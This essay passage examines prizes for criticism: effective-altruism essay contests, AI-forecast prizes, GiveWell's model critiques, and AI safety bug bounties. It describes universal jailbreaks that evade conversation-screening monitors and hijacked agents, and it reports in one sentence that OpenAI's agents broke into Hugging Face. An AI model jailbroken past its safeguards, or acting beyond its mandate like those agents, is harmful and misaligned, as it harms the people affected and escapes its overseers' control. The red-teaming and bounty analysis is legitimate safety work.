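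The other near miss is more awkward for the panel. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, by the pseudonymous Sven Rone, was about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a major EA donor who had promised to eventually give the movement his entire fortune. Rone argued that a movement that depends on a few very rich people has a reason to adopt political and moral views that suit them. The main example was 80,000 Hours, an EA organization that had covered Bankman-Fried very favorably while he was funding the movement. Rone wanted EA to identify and publicize such conflicts, and readers to be skeptical in the meantime.

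The essay did not win a prize. One judge listed it among entries worth reading that had missed the final cut. The judge hesitated to include it and didn't agree with every claim, but thought it raised an important risk in getting so much money from so few sources.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay wrote that the contest had done nothing to prevent the catastrophe, and that the judges had given the top prizes to long, well-formatted essays on familiar topics while ignoring the one person "vaguely gesturing at the actual problem".

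"Vaguely" is fair. Rone saw that Bankman-Fried's money could distort the movement's judgment and that a prominent EA organization was praising a man it had reason to please. Rone did not predict that FTX would fail or suggest that it was misusing its customers' deposits. A commenter on the contest results came somewhat closer by asking whether Bankman-Fried's wealth included fees from scams and money laundering in the crypto markets, and why EA wasn't more curious. But the fraud was in how FTX used the deposits, not where its fees came from. If EA had followed Rone's advice, it would probably have praised Bankman-Fried less and been less embarrassed by the collapse, but it would not have discovered the fraud.

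The judges passed over a sound argument about a conflict of interest, though not a warning that could have saved anyone's money. The person at the center of the conflict was paying for the contest, and every judge was helping to distribute FTX money, so recusal couldn't solve the problem. The call for entries may also have hurt the essay's chances, because Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned entrants against criticizing the actions or questioning the motives of a specific individual, especially without asking that person first. That is a reasonable rule for protecting junior staff from pile-ons, but it protects a billionaire just as much.

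The judges gave $1,000 to Jan Kulveit's *Ways money can make things worse*, a list of problems that funders should watch for, though they complained that it relied on stylized examples. So a general essay about the dangers of money won a prize while one that named the donor did not, as Alexander would expect. But this is only one pair of essays, and Kulveit's may simply have been better.

### Few entries, weak entries or biased judges

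Three explanations could account for a shortage of foundational winners. Few people may have submitted foundational criticism, or they may have submitted plenty of it but done it badly, or the judges may have marked it down because they disliked it. A list of winners can't separate these. Here are three invented contests, each with 300 entries and 30 winners, of which six are foundational:

| Invented contest | Foundational entries | Share that won | Other entries | Share that won |
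|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20% | 270 | 9% |
| B | 60 | 10% | 240 | 10% |
| C | 150 | 4% | 150 | 16% |

Foundational work won only a fifth of the prizes in each of the three contests. But foundational entrants had better odds of winning than others in contest A, equal odds in B, and much worse odds in C, a difference that can't be seen from the winners alone. The judges in A could hardly have done more for foundational criticism without lowering their standards.

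Win rates would reveal a problem in contest C, but we would need an independent measure of quality to tell whether the foundational entries were weak or the judges biased. Suppose outside graders, who don't know which entries won, pick out the strong ones, and all 30 winners are among them. If the graders find 25 strong foundational entries and 100 strong entries of other kinds, then 24 percent of the strong entries won in each group, and weakness explains the gap. If they find 75 of each, then 8 percent of the strong foundational entries won, compared with 32 percent of the other strong entries, which would be good evidence of bias. The graders would have their own opinions, so it would help to choose some who disagree with one another.

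Most of this work is possible for the real contest. Of the 341 entries, 105 came in through a form and the rest were posts on the EA Forum, where many are still public. A volunteer could classify the public ones and compute the win rates in a few weeks. The organizers could also use the nearly 800 votes to check whether judges with different philosophies scored the same entries differently.

Even with a single work, it is hard to tell whether people rejected it because it was weak or because they were biased. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticizing the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential. Cremer later said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, partly because people feared it would upset funders. Supporters of reform treat this as proof that EA punishes dissent. Under Vandaele's post, a commenter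 called Larks replied that the paper may just not have been very good, which would also explain the hostility. Another commenter, Jason, thought EA had never really rejected the democratic reforms that critics such as Cremer propose, and that earlier debates about most of them had been inconclusive.

The criteria could also have disadvantaged foundational entries even if the judges were unbiased. One judge speculated that the more an entry challenged EA's foundations, the less likely it was to offer crisp recommendations. Laying new foundations and deriving practical advice each take a lot of work, so few authors manage both. The judges' published comments fit this explanation. The judges complained that six of the seven foundational winners were abstract, vague or hard to act on, or offered no alternative, and they made similar complaints about roughly nine of the other 24. All of these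 entries won anyway, but a foundational entry near the threshold could easily have lost on this point.

Alexander thought there was a deeper reason why sweeping critics have so little to recommend. A new way of thinking usually arrives after people have noticed many specific failures of the old one, as when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's predictions. Critics who demand a new framework before then can't describe it, so they recommend things that everyone already agrees are good but nobody knows how to do. On this view, a hundred reviews like Sempere's would improve EA's foundations more than as many essays on the foundations themselves.

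Several of his readers disputed the history. They said Einstein got to relativity mainly through thought experiments, such as imagining himself chasing a beam of light, and later used results like Mercury's orbit to persuade other physicists. If they are right, a contest that rewards only specific findings might pay the astronomers and reject Einstein because he made no recommendations.

On the available evidence, the call for entries and the criteria probably kept out more foundational criticism than the judges' prejudices did. At least two people stayed away because they expected a cold reception, the most hostile critics never considered entering, and the judges openly preferred practical advice. This doesn't rule out bias on the panel. The clearest sign of bias is the conflict-of-interest essay, which threatened the movement's relationship with its richest new donor but challenged no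 philosophical assumption.

### A second panel of opponents

Nielsen suggested adding a panel of people strongly opposed to EA, perhaps united by some other ideology. He thought this would be amusing, and he wouldn't be surprised if the panel reached different conclusions. The judge with minority views quoted the idea with approval.

Judges opposed to EA would find some criticism comfortable too. A panel of socialists might reward an essay for attacking billionaires and overlook an error in its arithmetic. Opponents also couldn't use the contest's main test, because an essay that says EA is misguided won't change the mind of someone who already thinks so. The organizers would have to ask them a different question, such as which entry raises the problem EA is least able to answer. They would also have to find opponents willing to spend weeks reading about a movement they dislike. When a commenter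 asked about judges from outside EA, Moorhouse replied that he was curious which ones the commenter would have liked.

Different winners would not by themselves show that the first panel was biased, either. Open Philanthropy said that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners in its 2023 contest on AI forecasts, and it was not referring to a hostile panel. Judges who share a worldview still disagree a lot. To measure the effect of ideology, the organizers would first have to split the insiders into two groups and see how often they agree with each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two groups have 12 of 30 winners in common. Ideology hardly matters if the opponents share 11 winners with each group, but it matters a great deal if they share only two.

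The most useful result would be a short list of entries that the opponents rank near the top and the insiders rank near the bottom. Some would be bad essays that flatter EA's enemies, but others might be like Rone's. An organizer could check by reading the whole list in an afternoon.

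## Paying for a changed belief

Judges in the EA criticism contest could reward entries for changing minds on any subject. Between September 2022 and March 2023, three funders announced narrower contests, which offered money for arguments against their own published estimates, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe or the value of a dollar spent on bed nets.

### Half a million dollars for eight percentage points

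The FTX Future Fund, which was also paying for the EA criticism contest, made by far the largest offer. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) gave the fund's probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and set a prize for changing each probability.

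| Claim | Fund's estimate | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers a catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

A catastrophe here means extinction or a drastic loss of future potential. Beckstead and colleagues saw a real possibility that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more. Either discovery would have led the fund to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily expose the errors in speculation about AI but can't be bothered.

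Suppose two researchers each spend three months on the 15 percent estimate. One finds good grounds for keeping it, and the other makes a persuasive case for 7 percent. Only the second wins a threshold prize, worth $500,000, even though a funder about to spend a fortune based on an estimate also benefits from learning that it is sound. Because the prize depends on how far the estimate moves, whether or not it moves toward the truth, a researcher whose evidence supports 9 percent has a strong reason to stretch that evidence to argue for 7.

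A commenter raised this problem and suggested paying for essays that made the fund's views more resilient. Beckstead replied that this would have complicated the rules, and that the main way to make the fund's views more robust was to see the best arguments for very different ones. That works if strong challengers enter and fail to change the fund's views. But another commenter feared that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't rely on, and that the fund would take the lack of winners as evidence that it was right.

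People who agreed with the fund could still win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on one of the claims, and the standard critique of the fund's position could win the same amount. These prizes were hard to win. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was among the examples of past work that would have qualified as a reference. A researcher equally likely to succeed at either could expect to earn at least two and a half times as much by changing the fund's position as by supporting it.

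The thresholds also favored entrants who argued for a lower probability. One common measure of evidence is the factor by which it multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p). Getting from 15 percent to 35 required an entrant to triple the odds of catastrophe, while getting from 15 to 7 required dividing them by only 2.3. For the $1.5 million prizes, an entrant had to multiply the odds by 17 or divide them by a little under 6. The fund probably didn't intend this. Moving a probability by one percentage point takes more evidence near zero than near 50 percent, and the thresholds only partly allowed for that.

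Other commenters objected to what the prizes left out. One pointed out that lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 1.5 would make AI safety grants look a tenth as valuable, and so would showing that the problem costs ten times as much to solve. The commenter thought the cost argument would be much easier to make, but that argument couldn't win a threshold prize. Neither could an argument that AI is as dangerous as the fund believed but that some other cause matters more. Beckstead answered that the fund had started with something it could communicate and judge relatively cleanly. The fund also offered prizes of $15,000 to $50,000 for work that informed its overall perspective, which might have left some room for such arguments.

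Entrants had reason to distrust the judges, who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and would have had to admit a mistake to pay some of the prizes. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged this and added an outside jury of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. A forecasting company, Good Judgment Inc., would choose them. The jury would look for good entries that the fund had passed over, and could add prizes but not take any away. If the jury thought an entrant deserved one of the threshold prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such entrant per claim.

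This made ignoring a good argument expensive for the fund, though less expensive than accepting it. The jury could correct for the fund's prejudices, but it was going to read only entries that readers had upvoted or nominated, so an essay that the forums disliked might never have reached it. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on short-term questions, so the fund described them as a lay jury and claimed no special authority for them on events decades away.

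FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, more than a month before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely. The prizes therefore never showed whether $1.5 million would attract the experts who otherwise wouldn't bother.

### Staff as judges

Open Philanthropy didn't want the entrants' work to go to waste, and soon promised a contest of its own. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) offered a total of $225,000 to six winners, less than half of what the Future Fund had offered for crossing a single threshold. The new contest kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe, but dropped the thresholds.

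A panel of employees would give two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. A change in the shape of a forecast counted too. For example, a panelist might still put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 percent but decide that most of it falls before 2030, which would be a reason to spend sooner. An essay could also win by showing which research to do next, even if it changed nobody's estimate. Entrants no longer had a reason to push an estimate of 9 percent down to 7, but they had no fixed standard to hold the judges to.

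Schukraft and Favaloro kept the panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, but they published the range of the panelists' estimates. Panelists put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent, and the chance of catastrophe at about 5 to 50 percent. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 to move its own estimate for 2043 to either end of that range. Open Philanthropy's staff already disagreed by that much, although they worked together and could argue with one another without a prize. An essay of about 5,000 words, the length the organizers preferred, was unlikely to change many of their estimates by much.

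The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, because effective altruists tend to have strong and unusual views about AI. He later said that a foundation offering a prize to advance science would normally fill most of the panel with outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that staff might fail to recognize an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the contest was meant to update its own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent.

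A commenter called Larks defended this decision with the example of a social conservative on the panel. An essay might win by persuading that judge with arguments that Open Philanthropy found useless. Another commenter, David Mathers, replied that the foundation could commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse group instead of its own opinion.

Schukraft's answer makes sense for a contest meant to inform one funder. But when an entry doesn't change the staff's minds, they are poorly placed to judge whether it should have. This is why the Future Fund's jury was a good compromise. Open Philanthropy could have copied it by setting aside one prize for outsiders to award.

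The contest drew 135 entries. All six winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the panel. Schukraft thought this unsurprising because the contest sought the best challenges to the panel's views. But an entry could also have challenged the panel by being less skeptical. One reader's list of overlooked entries included Marius Hobbhahn's case for expecting powerful AI sooner. That essay did not win, though progress since 2023 has favored its conclusion.

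When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that its staff held many different views, and that the winners had not collectively moved even the judges "a ton". Another reader then asked whether any entry had changed a panelist's estimate in one of the ways the rules described, and nobody answered in the thread. Mowshowitz expected the effort to go to waste. The judges had said they liked some entries for clearly stating conclusions the judges rejected, so readers couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded anyone.

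Open Philanthropy gave the largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute as a retroactive prize for work that nobody had entered. The work was a tournament in which forecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It already supported the institute, with $6.3 million in grants it had recommended the previous December.

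### Interest rates and averaged fears

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors believed in either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

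r = ρ + γg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, including the chance of not living to spend the money, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Take ρ as 1 percent and γ as 1. Ordinary growth of 2 percent then gives an interest rate of 3 percent. If people expect AI to raise growth to 20 percent, the rate is 21 percent. If they expect ordinary growth but a 10 percent chance each year that AI kills them, it is about 13 percent. Long-term rates were nowhere near these levels, so either AI wasn't about to transform the world or a lot of investors were wrong.

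Several commenters under the results of Open Philanthropy's contest thought investors were obviously wrong. Daniel Eth observed that hardly anyone outside a few small communities and AI companies had taken AGI seriously until a few months earlier, so it was clear without looking at interest rates that markets weren't expecting it. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it in the contest. Matthew Barnett instead questioned whether low rates even show that markets expect nothing unusual. Investors might save more if they expect AI to lengthen their lives, or if they fear missing out on enormous wealth, and this would push rates down.

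Ted Sanders defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake thought AGI wasn't coming soon and that this was some evidence, even if they might be mistaken. Sanders had made a similar argument from the value of AI companies. A 10 percent chance of capturing 10 percent of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and nobody was investing anything close to that in Anthropic or DeepMind.

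Investors have since become much more optimistic about these companies. By the figures in Pollard's report on Anthropic's 2026 stock market debut, the seven founders' shares alone were worth about $140 billion. Anyone who treated early 2023 prices as an informed forecast would have badly underestimated what investors would soon pay for AI. This weakens the essay's main evidence, because it suggests that investors hadn't yet thought much about the subject. It doesn't settle the question about interest rates, since a company can become very valuable by selling software in an economy that grows at the usual speed.

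Alex Bates, who had won the most money in the EA criticism contest, received $25,000 for a paper on how to combine uncertain estimates. Bates split the path to an AI catastrophe into stages and collected people's probabilities for each. Multiplying several uncertain numbers usually produces many low results and a few very high ones. The high ones raise the average, so Bates argued that the typical risk is much lower than the average.

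How much lower depends on the method of averaging. Suppose three people put the risk at 1, 10 and 50 percent. The ordinary mean is about 20 percent. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which in this example is the cube root of the three odds multiplied together and gives about 9 percent. Critics pointed out that a single answer of zero would make the result zero. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean, which was 9.7 percent for Bates's data.

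Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has the best record in forecasting complex events, and suggested trimming extreme answers. But Sevilla objected that Bates had treated people's answers at different stages as independent. For example, if a model has two stages, and half the respondents answer 90 percent to both while the other half answer 10 percent to both, the pessimists' total is 81 percent and the optimists' is 1 percent, for a mean of 41 percent. If the answers are shuffled so that a pessimist's first answer may be paired with an optimist's second, the mean falls to 25 percent, even though no individual answer has changed.

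A recent event strengthens Sevilla's objection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which gave forecasters reason to raise their estimates of both how likely AI systems are to do things nobody asked for and how likely developers are to fail to contain them. When the same evidence affects several stages, it is less reasonable to treat them as separate. The break-in doesn't establish the total risk, and it has no bearing on which kind of average to use.

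### Checking GiveWell's working

GiveWell's contest began a few weeks before the Future Fund's and asked for much smaller changes. In *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, Arjmand (2022) invited people to find mistakes in the spreadsheets GiveWell uses to compare programs. Under GiveWell's (2022) rules, a critique should imply a change of roughly 10 percent or more in a program's estimated value, and its researchers would judge whether the critique ought to change how GiveWell allocates money. GiveWell set the deadline at the end of October so that it could consider every entry before making large funding decisions around the end of the year.

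The rules excluded new programs and arguments based purely on intuition. Michael Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, thought this contradicted the contest's name, because GiveWell was asking people to check its work rather than change its mind. His organization measures a charity's effect by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, and had found that treating depression with therapy did about nine times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. That work could have changed GiveWell's priorities far more than correcting a spreadsheet cell, but it fell outside the contest. Arjmand replied that narrow critiques were easier to compare and more likely to affect the coming decisions, and that GiveWell welcomed broader ones at any time.

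GiveWell received 49 eligible entries. It paid $20,000 each to two winners, $5,000 each to eight honorable mentions (including Bates's review of its model), and $500 each to the other 39. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique, for a total of $119,500. The statistics blog post *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) called such a contest "obviously a fantastic idea" because even a tiny improvement in large grants is worth paying for. For a funder that directs $100 million, the prizes would be worth their cost if the entries made its grants 0.12 percent more effective, not counting staff time.

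Noah Haber, one of the two winners, argued that GiveWell was likely to favor programs it knew little about. Suppose every program a funder considers is actually 8 times as good as giving people cash, and the funder supports any program it estimates to be at least 10 times as good. Good studies estimate some programs at between 7 and 9 times, so none of those qualify. Poor studies estimate the others at anywhere from 2 to 14 times, and those that reach 10 get funded. The funder expects the programs it supports to be about 12 times as good as cash, but they are only 8 times as good. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Haber wanted GiveWell to put a range on every input, simulate the results many times and rank programs by a cautious figure, such as the value each program has an 80 percent chance of exceeding.

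GiveWell replied a year later, in December 2023, with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which accepts the danger but rejects the main remedy. GiveWell already lowers individual inputs it finds hard to believe, and thought Haber's rule would penalize the same doubts again. It agreed to publish ranges for key inputs and, in some cases, for the final result. Its illustration for bed nets in Uganda gives a best guess of 18 times the value of cash, with a range from 7 to 27. GiveWell also found that differences between countries in its bed net estimates depended heavily on insecticide resistance data that was probably mostly noise, and it planned to correct this.

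GiveWell didn't expect these changes to shift its grants much, and it was slow to make them. When a reader later asked about the ranges for final results, a GiveWell researcher acknowledged they were still missing. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, by someone who co-wrote one of the honorable mentions, continues to argue for the full approach. GiveWell doubts that anyone will ever know which method is better, because that would require comparing both with the true values.

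The other winners, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, made six suggestions about the estimate for a program that provides chlorine for drinking water. GiveWell agreed that one calculation probably contained an error and that it had forgotten to allow for a decline in deaths from diarrhea. It declined to add a trial whose results it found implausible and which would have changed the combined estimate a lot. It expected the entry to change the program's estimated value by 5 to 10 percent, so one of the two best entries might not have reached the contest's guideline of 10 percent. GiveWell did not expect the contest as a whole to add or remove any recommended charity.

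Akash Kulgod's critique, which received an honorable mention, shows how much work a single critique can create for its target. Kulgod argued that adding iron to flour in India was about four times as good as giving people cash, while GiveWell, which had granted about $9.5 million for such programs, estimated nine times. Kulgod's largest point was about the cutoffs for anemia, a condition in which the blood contains too little hemoglobin. The usual cutoffs came from studies of mostly white people in North America and Europe. Sachdev and colleagues had proposed lower ones for India, which would reduce the estimated anemia rate among people under 20 from 44 percent to 25 percent.

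Martin (2023), in *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification*, describes how GiveWell reviewed the research, consulted three specialists and commissioned a report from one of them, who suspected that some people in the study only looked healthy and that recent infections had lowered their hemoglobin. Martin added that lower cutoffs might mainly remove mild cases, which make up nearly half of all anemia but only 5 percent of the estimated harm. GiveWell did not change its estimate. It later red teamed its own grants, and *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* lists insufficient attention to the burden of anemia among the problems. Kulgod had identified a part of the model that needed more scrutiny, though this doesn't prove Kulgod right about the cutoffs.

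### How long deworming lasts

The critique that inspired the contest had the clearest effect on GiveWell. Some charities treat children for parasitic worms, and GiveWell's case for funding them depends mainly on a trial in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and those who had been treated earned more. GiveWell averaged the results and assumed the gain would stay constant for 40 years of work.

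Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Plant noticed that the gain shrank from one survey to the next. *Deworming and decay*, published by the Happier Lives Institute in July 2022, put the decline at about 12 percent a year. At that rate, 28 percent of the original benefit is left after ten years and 8 percent after twenty. They calculated that the total economic benefit was 60 percent smaller than in GiveWell's model, which would put nearly all the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar for funding.

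Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that it had given too little weight to declining benefits, but thought the critics had overestimated the effect. They had started from GiveWell's average benefit and reduced it each year, but if benefits decline, the early years must have been better than average. The surveys were also imprecise, so some of the apparent decline could be chance.

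Cohen's other objection involves the way GiveWell discounts surprising results. It starts with a skeptical guess, called a prior, and combines it with the evidence:

estimate = (w₁ × prior + w₂ × evidence) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty, so more precise figures count for more. In Cohen's illustration, the prior is 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.25, so its weight is 16. A study finds an effect of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, so its weight is 1. The combined estimate is about 1.06, and it would be about 0.76 if the study had found an effect of 5. Halving the measured effect lowers the estimate by only 28 percent because GiveWell had already discounted most of that effect.

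Cohen guessed that the correction would lower the value of deworming by 10 to 30 percent. If GiveWell had made the correction in 2019, when the latest survey results came out, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. One of the critics later conceded that GiveWell's higher starting point was reasonable and that the critics' reply should have said so more clearly.

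The final correction came in April 2023, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023), which calculated the benefit in two ways. If the surveys were three noisy measurements of one constant effect, treatment raised income by about 1.4 percent throughout a working life, worth 0.115 in the model's units. If the decline was real, the gain fell from about 1.6 percent after 10 years to 1.3 percent after 20 and kept shrinking, which was worth 0.093. Cohen weighted the two interpretations equally, giving an estimate of 0.104, about 10 percent below the old figure.

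Under this method, even a reader who was certain that the benefits decline would cut GiveWell's estimate by only 19 percent, compared with 60 percent in the original critique. Cohen called the equal weights "highly subjective". Ten other studies of childhood programs offered little guidance, since three suggested declining benefits, two growing benefits and five were mixed. A fifth survey of the Kenyan participants was under way and might help. McGuire thought the update clearly improved the analysis, and that each percentage point could affect where hundreds of thousands of dollars went.

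The correction was at the bottom of Cohen's first range, so the money involved was probably closer to $2 million than $8 million. That is still about a hundred times the $20,000 the critics received, although the benefit depends on how much better the alternative grants were.

### Seeing a belief change

Anyone can follow the deworming critique through GiveWell's records. GiveWell (2023) lists the decay adjustment as one of 20 changes in the April 3, 2023 version of its model. It usually gives the reason for each change and the percentage effect on the affected programs. After the contest, one of its researchers sorted the entries into 100 separate suggestions and tracked which ones needed more work. An outsider can compare the old and new versions of the model and see whether a program still meets the bar for funding.

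A public spreadsheet also helps critics state exactly what they want changed. *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, McGuire, Plant and Dupret's entry to the contest, works out its twelve objections in a modified copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. One objection concerns the assumption that 34 percent of the benefit of bed nets comes from higher income later in life. GiveWell could dispute the replacement figure, but not the effect that figure would have on the result.

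Beckstead had no such file for his 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043. He described it as a blend of several intuitive models, including one in which AGI could require anywhere from as much computation as a brain uses to hundreds or thousands of times less than evolution used. A critic could refute one of these models without knowing how much the overall estimate should change. It is also hard to say how a lower probability should affect the grants. If the estimated chance of catastrophe halved, the fund might halve its AI safety budget, or keep it the same if AI remained its best option by a wide margin.

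Forecasts also change for reasons unrelated to the essays. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while people were still writing entries that could go to Open Philanthropy's contest. If a panelist's estimate for 2043 rose from 20 percent to 30 percent over the following year, the cause might have been an essay or using ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy could have separated the two by asking panelists to write down their probabilities immediately before and after reading each finalist, then publishing the changes anonymously. This would have taken each panelist a minute or two per essay and shown whether any entry had moved an estimate, which a reader had asked.

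Even GiveWell's records don't always show who deserves credit for a change. Several entrants questioned its calculation of malaria deaths. When GiveWell announced the winners, it said that a corrected calculation had existed internally for several months. In June 2023 it published a new method, which raised its estimates for bed nets by 4 to 27 percent, so the entrants may at most have persuaded it to publish sooner.

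## Paying for each demonstrated fault

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got the model to answer five questions it is supposed to refuse, without alerting the system that screens conversations. OpenAI can start checking an entry by pasting the prompt into a new chat, whereas GiveWell took nine months to decide how far one critique of deworming should move its estimate.

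A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that does this across many requests.

An essay contest pays for whatever its judges admire. In a safety bounty, the company states the condition for payment in advance, checks each claim by reproducing it, and pays a fixed or capped amount for each fault. OpenAI still decides how much a partial success is worth, but an entrant who clears all five questions in its bounty doesn't have to persuade anyone that the result matters.

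OpenAI once doubted that paying for each fault could work for AI. When it began paying for security holes in 2023, it excluded the behavior of its models because such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Programmers can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and training it against one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. A company can therefore use a bounty on a model's behavior to learn how hard its safeguards are to beat, even when the bounty doesn't lead to a lasting repair.

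### What the companies pay for

These are the main offers for faults in how AI systems behave, as of late 2026:

| Program | What earns money | Maximum | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
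| Anthropic, biology | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 | Approved or invited researchers |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, theft of user data, theft of a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |

OpenAI (2026) opened its general program in March. It mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending email. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top payment goes to reports that describe a serious, consistently reproducible fault and recommend a fix. Mowshowitz had complained that the EA contest also preferred critics who brought solutions.

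The general program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles privately. In July OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the EA Forum in June 2026, says Anthropic has similar entry rules and also requires an agreement. It gives Anthropic's current maximum reward as $35,000. The maximum was $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2024.

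A sponsor gets a lot of work for its money because it pays only those who succeed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a demonstration version of Claude in one week-long challenge. Four teams shared $55,000, or about 18 cents per conversation.

Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has drafted a five-level scale for grading them. Staff score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. They may raise the resulting grade but not lower it. Anthropic presents the scale as a common language for companies and governments. It would also work well for setting bounties, because a sponsor that can't lower a grade has less room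 to underpay.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the program excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems. Before creating this separate program, Google had paid more than $430,000 for faults in its AI products. Other developers offered less. In a July 2025 comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists no bounty for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

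Finding ordinary security flaws still pays much better than finding safety flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now offers up to that amount for an exceptional vulnerability in its software. This is 23 times the maximum in its general safety program, which gives researchers who could work on either a financial reason to choose security.

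### Six rewards

Few people have collected anything from OpenAI's general safety program. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports six rewards, with an average over the previous three months of $250, the minimum. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that a few days after the launch, the public tally on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the program, showed two rewards averaging $500. The two counts are compatible. If the other four rewards were $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, roughly a quarter of what one excellent report could earn.

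The critique dates the program to July 2025, which would make six rewards almost a year's total. But OpenAI announced the public program on March 25, 2026, so the six may cover only about three months, unless a private phase came first. OpenAI's security program had 417 rewards by then, but had been running since 2023.

The critic thought OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust. It was also possible that few people knew about the program, or that OpenAI was rejecting valid reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why. Six rewards from 30 reports would suggest that hardly anyone is looking, while six from 3,000 would suggest that the reports were weak or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay.

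The critic also objected to OpenAI's requirement that a fault be reproducible at least half the time, since one success can do serious damage. The requirement is narrower than the critic implied, because OpenAI's announcement applies it only to attacks that hijack a user's agent. But the objection is strong for those attacks. OpenAI's rule would exclude an attack that works 5 percent of the time, even though it would hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents that encountered it.

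The threshold does save OpenAI work. If an attack succeeds half the time, a tester who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance. OpenAI could ask the reporter to make those attempts and then check its own records of the conversations. The rules partly allow for this, since OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks with a large impact if the reporter can show they weren't flukes.

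Secrecy is harder to avoid in biology bounties, because publishing a winning prompt could help someone make a weapon. This risk doesn't justify hiding the number of reports, the number of rewards or the general grounds for rejection.

### What Rethink Priorities expected

In a 2023 report on safety bounties, the think tank Rethink Priorities concluded that they were worth trying, though likely to be less successful than security bounties because faults in AI systems are harder to fix. It expected them to produce vivid examples of AI going wrong, find talented testers, back up professional audits, and yield a few new insights.

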